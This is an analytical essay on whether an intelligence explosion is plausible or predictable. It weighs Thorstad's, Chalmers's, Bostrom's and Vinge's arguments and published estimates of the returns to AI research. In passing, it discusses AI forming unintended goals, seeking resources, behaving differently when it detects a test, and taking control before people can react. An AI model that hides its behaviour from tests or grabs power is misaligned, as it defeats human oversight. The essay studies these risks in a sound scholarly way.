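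Odds of winning have a clear meaning in chess because the point of the game is to win. Elsewhere they don't measure how much better one system is than another. A model that beats another in 99.9 percent of programming contests has odds of about a thousand to one, but we would not conclude that it is a thousand times as good at programming.

Ord points out that if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so for this kind of growth it doesn't matter which of the two we measure. For anything slower, "exponential growth in intelligence" means little until someone specifies the units. This weakens both sides of the argument. Thorstad can't infer from a straight line on a chart that intelligence grows too slowly for an explosion, and Chalmers can't assume that a 10 percent gain in intelligence means the same thing at every level.

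### Chalmers's single example

Thorstad finds just one observation supporting Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the comparison between Turing and an average person, and calls this the observational argument.

One observation can't show that a pattern will persist, and this one comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Thorstad is willing to accept that the thesis held then, but he doubts that it will keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement.

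Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design. He suggests that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design an intelligent machine. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability, but then the Turing example would no longer fit. Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, and the gap in computer design ability between Turing and an average person looks large, not small.

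The AI researcher Drew McDermott had made the related objection that a series of gains can reach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every gain is at least a certain size. This answers the mathematical point but leaves open whether anyone can build the next machine in the series. Chalmers expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods instead of refining one method until it produced no further gains.

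Thorstad is right that the evidence is far too thin, but his complaint about extraordinary growth rates applies less well to Chalmers than to Bostrom, because Chalmers allowed decades for each step. A thousandfold rise over seventy years requires growth of about 10 percent a year, and computing power has long grown much faster than that. Chalmers still lacks a reason to think that intelligence would keep growing at such a rate for seventy years.

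### Bostrom's case for easy progress

Bostrom gives more detail, and Thorstad examines all of it. Bostrom's argument holds only if recalcitrance, the effort each further gain in intelligence takes, stays low while the machine rises far above human level.

Several of his scenarios are plausible. Once engineers have simulated one human brain, they might quickly simplify the simulation or copy other people's brains. An AI trained on a small database might improve by absorbing the entire Library of Congress, and any AI might do better on more or faster chips. Thorstad accepts that such things could happen but sees no sign that the gains would continue for long enough to produce superintelligence. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. That comparison is a little hasty, since no single person has read more than a tiny fraction of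 the collection. Still, an AI that had absorbed all of it would be far from one that keeps improving itself.

Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight could take a program all the way to superintelligence, or that AI could improve sharply once it reasons well enough to work on its own design. Thorstad thinks both suggestions restate the core hope without evidence. That still seems fair about the single insight. The second suggestion has gained some support since Thorstad wrote, because AI now writes most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. This shows that AI can contribute to its own development, but not that each contribution makes the next one easier.

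The only historical evidence in this part of Bostrom's case is Moore's law. He supposes that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant, so the effort needed for each extra unit of capacity must have fallen as fast as capacity rose. If the machine begins to supply the effort, its capacity in the model soon becomes infinite. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since each doubling took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also objects that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

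The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, the doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many as the doubling in 1971. Even if the later doubling took eighteen times the effort, the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Bostrom's model would still reach infinity at a finite date with those figures, if machine effort were proportional to the number of transistors. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors. That is probably true, but without a scale for intelligence nobody can say how much more slowly. Bostrom has the same problem, because he draws a conclusion about intelligence from evidence about chips.

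### An attempted disproof

In "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle", a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's article, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that the argument for an intelligence explosion must fail. His case, as Chalmers summarises it, comes from the theory of computation. Every ordinary computer program can do only what a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, could do with enough time and memory. Mathematicians can also describe more powerful machines, which would solve problems that no ordinary program can, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop. An ordinary machine can't create one of these, so Bringsjord argued that a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach AI far beyond the human level. He also held that human minds belong to the more powerful class, which would mean that AI could never even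 match them.

Chalmers's best answer is that intelligence varies enormously among systems of the ordinary class. Mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to it, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think Einstein was near the top. The theorem also covers only what a machine can create from its own workings and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can match, an AI that could experiment on the physical world might discover one and build a device that uses it. Chalmers saw little reason to believe human minds are in the more powerful class. If something natural in the brain does put them there, engineers might be able to build the same thing into a machine.

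The superintelligence that Good and Chalmers described is a machine much better than people at the kinds of thinking people already do. Bringsjord's disproof applies to machines that solve problems no computer can solve. It gives no reason to think that the machine Good and Chalmers described is impossible, and it doesn't address how fast anyone could build one.

### Unsupported and false

Thorstad's wording has shifted between calling the intelligence explosion hypothesis false and calling it unsupported, though an unsupported claim can still be true. In a 2022 working paper, he said that the hypothesis rests on implausible growth assumptions. In the version later published in *Philosophical Studies*, he calls those assumptions undersupported instead, but also says that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. His reasons support the milder charge, that the hypothesis is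 unsupported. He writes that they don't make an explosion physically impossible, but place a burden on its advocates to produce strong arguments, which he thinks they have not done.

He argues that weak arguments justify only low confidence because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before we look at the evidence. The starting probability can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. It should move someone who started at one chance in a thousand to about one in a hundred, and someone who started at one in ten to slightly better than even.

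Thorstad doesn't give a starting probability for the claim, and some of his critics deny that it is so improbable. A commenter on *Summary* cited research suggesting that the world economy has followed a hyperbolic curve over the long run, and saw nothing extraordinary in expecting the pattern to roughly continue. But population growth no longer follows that curve, so anyone who expects the acceleration to resume needs a reason. The usual reason is that AI would again let inventions increase the number of inventors. That is the point in dispute, so history alone can't settle who bears the burden of proof.

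Felten's version of the burden of proof works better against Good than against later writers. One plausible alternative is enough to refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but not the experts' weaker claim that automating AI research could lead to one.

The same commenter thought that the strongest arguments don't depend on measuring intelligence. If investment makes AI research labour cheaper fast enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically, and intelligence would probably rise with it, however we measure it. The commenter admitted that this would establish only that AI did orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, not that it was orders of magnitude more intelligent.

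That argument avoids most of the objections to Chalmers, Bostrom and the chess record, because it doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. It remains open to the objections about diminishing returns and bottlenecks, but researchers can try to measure those. Thorstad distinguishes weaker economic claims from the claim he criticizes, and says they merit serious consideration, though he calls them highly contentious. The scenario in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation is closer to these claims than to Bostrom's curve. It requires returns to research well above 1, but not a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

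## What it means to say the outcome cannot be predicted

People who say that nobody can foresee the outcome of an intelligence explosion need a reason besides acceleration, since a process can speed up on a known schedule. They have given at least four:

- Nobody can foretell the moves of an agent more intelligent than they are.
- The models that people use to understand history will stop working.
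- The pace depends on small differences in the returns to research.
- The result depends on the goals of AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Some are predictions that events could prove wrong, while others mainly admit ignorance.

### The moves of a better player

Most people who watch the former chess champion Garry Kasparov play can't predict his next move. If they could, they would play as well as he does by making the moves they predicted. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than any human can't predict its exact moves without a computer's help. But the more confident the programmers are in its strength, the surer they can be that it will win.

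*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains what Yudkowsky means by calling Kasparov a great chess player when he can't guess Kasparov's moves. In an imagined match between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G, Yudkowsky would guess the same move for either player in any given position, because he plays too badly to tell them apart. But he still expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A win for Mr. G would count against this belief, so the belief is testable even though it doesn't specify any of the moves.

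In his other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

A stronger chess player's moves are unpredictable in a different way from dice rolls. Suppose Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. He is as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas if Kasparov makes one, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

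Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that mindless things can also have predictable ends and unpredictable paths. Nobody can calculate how a pinball will bounce off the bumpers, but it ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader answered that we can work out where the pinball will end up from the odds of each bounce, but we can't work out who will win a chess game from the odds of each of Kasparov's moves unless we also know that he is trying to win. A thermostat is a better counterexample. It keeps a room at 20°C, though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This combination of known ends and unknown steps is ordinary, and people have relied on it for a long time.

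*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the chess example into a short proof. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition.

The proof rules out only a person who can predict every decision, so someone could still predict most of them. A child who has mastered noughts and crosses can predict much of how a superintelligence would play it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. But the theorem applies to spreadsheets as much as to AI, and programmers can still prove things about a particular program.

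He concludes that AI can never be completely safe. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the proof, because safety doesn't require anyone to know each action in advance. The visitor can safely get into the car without knowing the route if the friend is a careful driver.

How much we can foresee also depends on the setting. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. The prediction that the better player will win is also less safe outside chess, because chance events can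 affect the result. An AI whose plan depended on next month's storms could fail however intelligent it was.

The claim is that observers will fail to foresee what a more capable system does, but can usually predict that it will reach its goal if they know the goal and the system is capable enough. This rules out any safety method that needs a full list of the system's actions beforehand. The problem can arise without an intelligence explosion, since the makers of Deep Blue already couldn't predict its exact moves. In an explosion, the machines would have the same problem, because an AI that designed a more intelligent successor couldn't foresee the successor's exact moves either.

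### When models of history stop working

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made a much broader claim at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge reasoned from the difference between people and other animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. People can try out ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds that could do this much faster still would be as different from us as we are from animals. He said he could only offer analogies for what might happen a month or two after such minds appeared, and he compared it to the rise of humankind.

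Vinge also reported that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not know. His report is weak evidence about history, because it may show only that authors find it hard to write convincing characters cleverer than themselves.

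Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that only runs faster, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that is better in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Most of the economists' models describe the weaker kind, in which AI supplies more research labour of roughly human quality. We could reason about millions of such researchers much as we reason about a very large organisation with plenty of time. These models can therefore support a forecast of rapid progress, but they give little support to Vinge's claim that the result would be beyond our understanding.

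For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. One of them, Bostrom, thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. Unpredictability in this sense means that we cannot know what will happen, which is a much stronger claim than that we don't know now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell what effect their actions would have.

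Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several such agents competed, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Finney (1998) argued that even if we were like ants beside these new minds, we could predict some of what they do, since ants predict some of what people do.

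Bostrom's predictions are bold, and the one about space travel assumes a lot about what a superintelligence would want. But the critics needed only one successful forecast to refute the claim that none is possible, and Finney's example of the ants makes such a forecast easy to imagine. Vinge (1998) replied in *Singularity* with the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This would be wrong if people understood those later inventions as well as they now understand the steam engine, but nobody can check until such AI exists.

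### Infinity in an equation

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for the point at which a curve in a model reaches infinity. Ord notes that futurists have borrowed the word for all kinds of turning points, often with an almost mystical undertone. Physicists often treat a singularity as a sign that the model must fail before that point and that something it leaves out will take over. Ord suggests reading models of AI progress the same way.

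A growth equation can be accurate for a long time before it fails. Suppose that A grows exponentially at first but has a ceiling M:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/M)

Here g is the initial growth rate. When A is at 1 percent of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1 percent below that of a true exponential, which is hard to notice. At half the ceiling the rate is half of g, and at the ceiling growth stops. Ord points out that growth along a curve that heads for infinity can slow in the same way. The curve might fit for only a few years, but capabilities could rise by many orders of magnitude in that time.

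The 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions has now reached its end date. A simple curve of the same type gives the world population as 202 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.

| Year | People, according to the curve | Actual number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 4.0 billion | 4 billion |
| 2000 | 7.8 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 34 billion | about 7.8 billion |
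| 2025 | 202 billion | about 8.2 billion |

The population curve in the 1960 paper reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A little over eight billion people were alive that day. The curve was still accurate fifteen years after publication, so it was useful for a while, but nobody should have taken its last decades literally.

Population growth slowed when the equation failed, whereas Vinge expected our models to fail when change became too fast and strange to follow. An equation that reaches infinity therefore doesn't support his claim, which needs a separate argument about minds better than ours. From the infinity alone, we can predict only that something missing from the equation will intervene before the date when it reaches infinity. We can't tell what that will be or how capable AI will be by then.

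### Popper's argument about all invention

Vinge held that the future would be unknowable after superhuman AI and more knowable before it. The philosopher Karl Popper had denied that the course of history was predictable even without AI. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*.

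1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development that would serve as a basis for prediction.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper found convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone who fully understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have made much of the discovery. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. The same limit would apply to an AI that did all the world's research.

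If Popper is right, nobody could have predicted the course of history after the printing press or the transistor, and nobody can predict it after AI. The journalist Samuel Brittan, quoted on Routledge's page for the book, thought the argument put an end to "all attempts at futurology".

The claim that we cannot predict future knowledge at all goes too far. Mises Wire discusses the objection that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. We can also foresee at least part of what people will know in the future, because they will keep much of what we know now, including today's mathematics.

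Moore's law is a harder case for Popper's third step. For decades, engineers could forecast roughly how many transistors a chip would hold ten years later, before anyone knew all the inventions that would make it possible. Popper allowed for such limited predictions, since he accepted that economists could test a theory by predicting what would happen under given conditions. His argument holds for what will be discovered, but the pace and effects of discoveries are sometimes predictable.

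The unpredictability of what AI researchers will discover is therefore not unique to AI, so proponents of an intelligence explosion can't use it to set AI apart from other technologies. It also doesn't help sceptics show that the pace of AI progress can't be forecast.

### Losing people as a constant

Forecasters have always been able to assume that people will stay much the same. Nobody in 1900 could have designed a television, but a forecaster could safely assume that viewers would enjoy stories, take about twenty years to grow up and think no faster than their grandparents. Yudkowsky's "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog, 2007) traces Vinge's position to the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far.

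If AI systems decided what to invent, buy and build, forecasters could no longer rely on what they know about how people make those decisions. No earlier technology took the decisions away from people, so this is the best candidate for a kind of unpredictability specific to AI. Vinge also thought superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. Without them, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

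But for this to happen, AI would have to do more than research. A lab could automate all its experiments while people went on choosing its goals, buying its products and voting on its regulation. It is also partly up to people whether they keep making such decisions, so an intelligence explosion would not automatically take those decisions away from them.

Human behaviour has not been perfectly constant either. The population curve failed because families got smaller, which required no change in human brains. AI systems might in some respects be easier to forecast than people, because developers can put copies of the same model in a thousand test situations, while historians cannot rerun an event with the same people. But tests of one model may reveal little about a much more capable successor, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

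If humans no longer made the decisions, forecasts based on human habits would become unreliable, but this would not rule out forecasts based on physics or on an AI's design and goals.

Acceleration would also make prediction harder in a more ordinary way, by shortening how far ahead forecasters can see. Suppose they can see about ten years ahead at the current pace of discovery. If research becomes ten times as fast and everything else stays the same, they can see only about one year ahead. They can foresee as many discoveries as before, but the forecast will be much less useful to a government that needs three years to pass a law.

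### A pace that depends on small differences

In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky set the threshold for an intelligence explosion at an average of 1.000 further improvements for each improvement. A very small difference in that average may determine whether an explosion occurs or the improvements die out.

Two hypothetical labs each take a year to double the efficiency of their AI. In the first, every later doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before, and in the second it takes 5 percent more. After three doublings the labs are less than four months apart, so an observer could easily confuse them. But the first lab completes its fortieth doubling after about 17 years, while the second needs about 121.

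The pace of AI self-improvement is hard to know in advance, but it may not be unknowable. Fermi's team had to find the threshold at which its nuclear reactor would sustain a chain reaction. They built the reactor in layers and used neutron measurements from the completed layers to estimate how many they would need. Researchers could try to measure the returns to AI research in a similar way, but this would be harder because those returns may change as AI improves, whereas uranium's behavior stays the same.

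Small differences in the return to research matter this much only near the threshold of 1. If the return were 1.9, an error of 0.1 would change the speed of the explosion but not whether it happened. If it were 0.3, the same error would still leave the return too low for an explosion. Anyone who argues that tiny differences make the pace unpredictable is therefore assuming that the true return is close to 1.

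Of the four claims, this one most clearly admits a lack of knowledge, and better data could make it out of date. Until then, it is a reason to doubt both confident forecasts of an explosion and confident denials. Not knowing the pace makes preparation harder. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that AI able to take control before anyone could react would call for a very different approach from AI that improved gradually over decades.

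### Goals that nobody has chosen yet

The visitor can predict that the car will end up at the airport only because the visitor knows the friend wants to go there. If the driver is a stranger who might be going anywhere, the visitor can predict neither the turns nor the destination. Similarly, when we can't foresee an AI's moves, we can predict the outcome only if we know its goals.

Developers do not simply write an AI's goals into it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that training can produce abilities nobody expected, and that an AI may form goals only very indirectly related to its training objective. It also describes a range of systems that people might deliberately build, from an AI that is loyal to its user to a more sovereign one that follows its own goals while broadly serving the common good. In a world full of loyal AIs, users' quarrels would probably continue through their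 AIs, while a world run by a sovereign AI would depend on that AI's idea of the common good.

In 1998, Bostrom was more hopeful about predicting the outcome. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and it would be very good at making the world fit those values. We might then only have to work out what its creators will value. He thought there might be a fairly small number of plausible answers, each leading to a different final state of the world. This assumes that the creators give the AI the values they intend. Bostrom treated failure to do so as the result of a serious mistake, but if training can produce unintended goals, such mistakes may be easy to make.

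Some of an AI's behavior may be predictable without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine. From its superconducting cables, they could guess that it moves electrical energy efficiently, even if they didn't know what the energy was for. Almost any large project needs energy, so a very capable AI might seek it whatever its final goal. Yampolskiy goes further, claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. That is too strong, because an AI that wanted only to finish a short task and then stop might have little use for more energy.

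The claim that the result depends on unknown goals partly reflects ignorance, since developers can't be sure what goals training will produce. It also reflects choices that people have not yet made. An architect who hasn't designed a building can't say how many floors it will have, even with no information missing, because the number hasn't been decided. Until people make those choices, the claim rules out unconditional forecasts of a good or bad outcome, but we can still work out what would follow from a particular goal.

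### Predicting ruin and abundance

Critics sometimes object that the same people call the future unpredictable and then predict it in detail. The objection is often fair when applied to a whole movement, because people have combined ideas that don't fit together. Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools in his 2007 post.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
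| Event Horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything about what follows |
| Intelligence Explosion | Better minds can design still better ones | Progress surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 can't also hold that the future becomes unknowable once AI surpasses us. The forecast also conflicts with a strong intelligence explosion, in which progress by then would have been much faster than Moore's law predicts. And anyone who predicts a surge to superintelligence is making a claim about the period that is supposed to be unknowable.

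Vinge is open to the same charge. In the essay where he wrote that our models must be discarded, he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and the human era to end shortly afterwards. The date is consistent with discarding our models, because he based it on hardware trends that he expected to continue until then. His expectation that the human era would end is harder to reconcile with an unknowable future. He also discussed human extinction as one possibility, and hoped that people could still influence how the change began. That makes sense only if some consequences are foreseeable, as his weaker claim of 1998 allows.

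Other writers can answer that an outcome may be predictable even when the path to it is not. In their 2012 survey, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They did not need to know what a superintelligence would do each day to say this, just as Yudkowsky does not need to know Kasparov's next move to predict that he will win.

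The answer supports predictions of abundance better than predictions of ruin. If a very capable AI wants what people want, we can expect it to achieve much of that, just as we expect the friend to reach the airport. People who predict ruin usually can't start from a known goal. They argue instead that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would want resources that people need, and that few such goals leave much room for us. This argument could justify confidence about the outcome without knowing the path to it. But it depends on whether training produces AI with ambitious goals and whether people could stop such an AI, and the chess example doesn't help answer either question.

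People can also foresee a choice without knowing how it will turn out. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that rapid progress would bring, including new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the danger that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power. It calls them forks in the road and urges people to prepare. This is consistent with saying the outcome cannot be predicted, as long as nobody claims to know how each one will turn out.

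A forecast that AI will bring either ruin or abundance can be wrong, because it excludes the many outcomes in between. If AI far more capable than people arrived and life went on much as before, with the benefits spreading over several decades as those of electricity did, the forecast would have failed, even if the forecasters had claimed to know little about the path.

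## How fast AI research meets diminishing returns and shortages of computing power

If AI did all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress would speed up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubled efficiency, which means a return to research above 1. Published estimates of this return for AI cluster around 1, with ranges that extend well to either side. These estimates may be too high for a lab that can't add chips, because they come from years when AI companies were buying many more chips every year.

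### The eighteen-fold fall behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. It fell in nearly every field they examined. Research productivity in the United States economy fell about 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed. For chips, it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

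The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while the research effort doubled just over four times, which is a return to research of about 5. If chips had done their own design work, and if a chip with twice as many transistors had been worth twice as many designers, that return would have made progress accelerate enormously, despite the eighteen-fold fall that people often cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Progress didn't accelerate that way because people designed the chips.

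The same calculation for the whole economy gives a return of about 0.3. Part of the difference comes from measuring chips by their number of transistors, which is easy to increase. A chip with twice as many transistors is usually less than twice as useful, so measuring usefulness instead would give chips a lower return. But returns clearly vary a great deal between fields, so an average of other fields is weak evidence about AI.

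### Estimates for software and AI

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating the return. Besides dividing one growth rate by the other, they used statistical methods that fit the whole history and show how uncertain the estimate is. For the open-source chess program Stockfish, one of their test cases, they estimated a return of about 0.8. Software resembles AI research more than farming or medicine does, but Stockfish is a single mature program that already plays close to perfect chess.

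Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, and concluded that the return could well be above 1. Later that year, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research, using a central value of 1.2 for the return and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. These probabilities depend on ranges they chose partly by judgement, since nobody has yet measured the return at a lab where AI does all the research.

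The return also doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, points out that Chan and colleagues assume doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This is generous, since economists usually expect duplicated work to keep the gain below twofold. The scenario in which progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half implies a return of 1.4. With the same return but a doubled workforce making progress only 1.5 times as fast (λ = 0.6), the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

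Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and for capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). The figures for efficiency growth come from earlier studies. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, with data on how long research tasks take people. Together, these give a rough estimate of the share of research work that AI still can't do.

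The estimates are 1.07 for the efficiency return and 3.45 for the capability return, but the ranges for both extend well below 1. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both returns were high enough for an explosion in 49 percent of the draws. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency grew. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mainly reflects uncertainty about it.

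| What the estimate covers | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014, from Bloom and colleagues' figures | about 5 | |
| United States economy, from Bloom and colleagues' figures | about 0.3 | |
| Stockfish, from Erdil and colleagues | about 0.8 | |
| Three areas of AI research, from Chan and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.9 | well below 1 in two of the three |
| AI software, from Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
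| AI efficiency, from Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| AI efficiency, from Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | |

Several of the estimates for AI use the same few studies of efficiency, so their agreement that the return is near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which most models of an intelligence explosion already assume.

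### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent found

The estimates so far describe a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback loop was by mid-2026, with people still doing much of the work. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calculation, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

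The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The last term is 6.5, the slope of the line relating models' scores to the computing power used in training. A 1 percent gain in efficiency therefore adds 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

The middle term then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher, which is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to increase the lab's research effort by about 15 percent. Equivalently, research effort has to double about every 4.5 points, because each doubling of efficiency raises the score by that much and has to lead to the next doubling.

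Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much effort a point actually adds by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points means that productivity doubles every 8 points, or grows about 9 percent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). The loop therefore had a little over half the strength it needed.

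All of these inputs are uncertain. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the calculation | Effort needed per point | Effort added per point | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year, not 3-fold | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
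| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain came entirely in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |

Efficiency growth matters most. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone. Estimates for the whole process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, and at 10-fold the loop would already be self-sustaining. The lowest estimate, 1.5-fold, applies only to small models.

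The growth of research effort is almost as uncertain. Staff at the leading labs had been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so threefold is a reasonable rough figure for past growth. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than the calculation assumes, and efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1.

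The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure would describe only how much faster people do their own tasks. Research also needs experiments, which take just as long to run even if an engineer writes the code sooner.

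The 9 percent figure makes the loop look too weak because it is an average over 16 points, and the early models in that period added almost nothing. Each improvement in models seems to help researchers more than the one before. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, did far more for them than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the last 8 points produced the whole gain, the loop is now slightly above the threshold, even though it was far below it on average. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself in 2025 and early 2026, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the next few points.

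### Why Naam finds a larger gap

By this calculation the loop would need to be about 1.8 times as strong. Naam uses the same model with different inputs and puts the shortfall at five to ten times. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues deliberately used a generous figure to show that the loop fell short even then, while Naam was estimating its actual strength.

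Two of the corrections in the table are enough to account for the difference between the two gaps. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff contribute a third of the research effort and become four times as productive, total effort rises only about 1.6-fold, and the loop would need to be about five times as strong. If they become only twice as productive, it would need to be about eleven times as strong.

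Naam also relies on figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. These figures suggest that research effort has grown far less than the use of AI. But the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of effort, because a researcher with better tools might run the same number and learn more from each.

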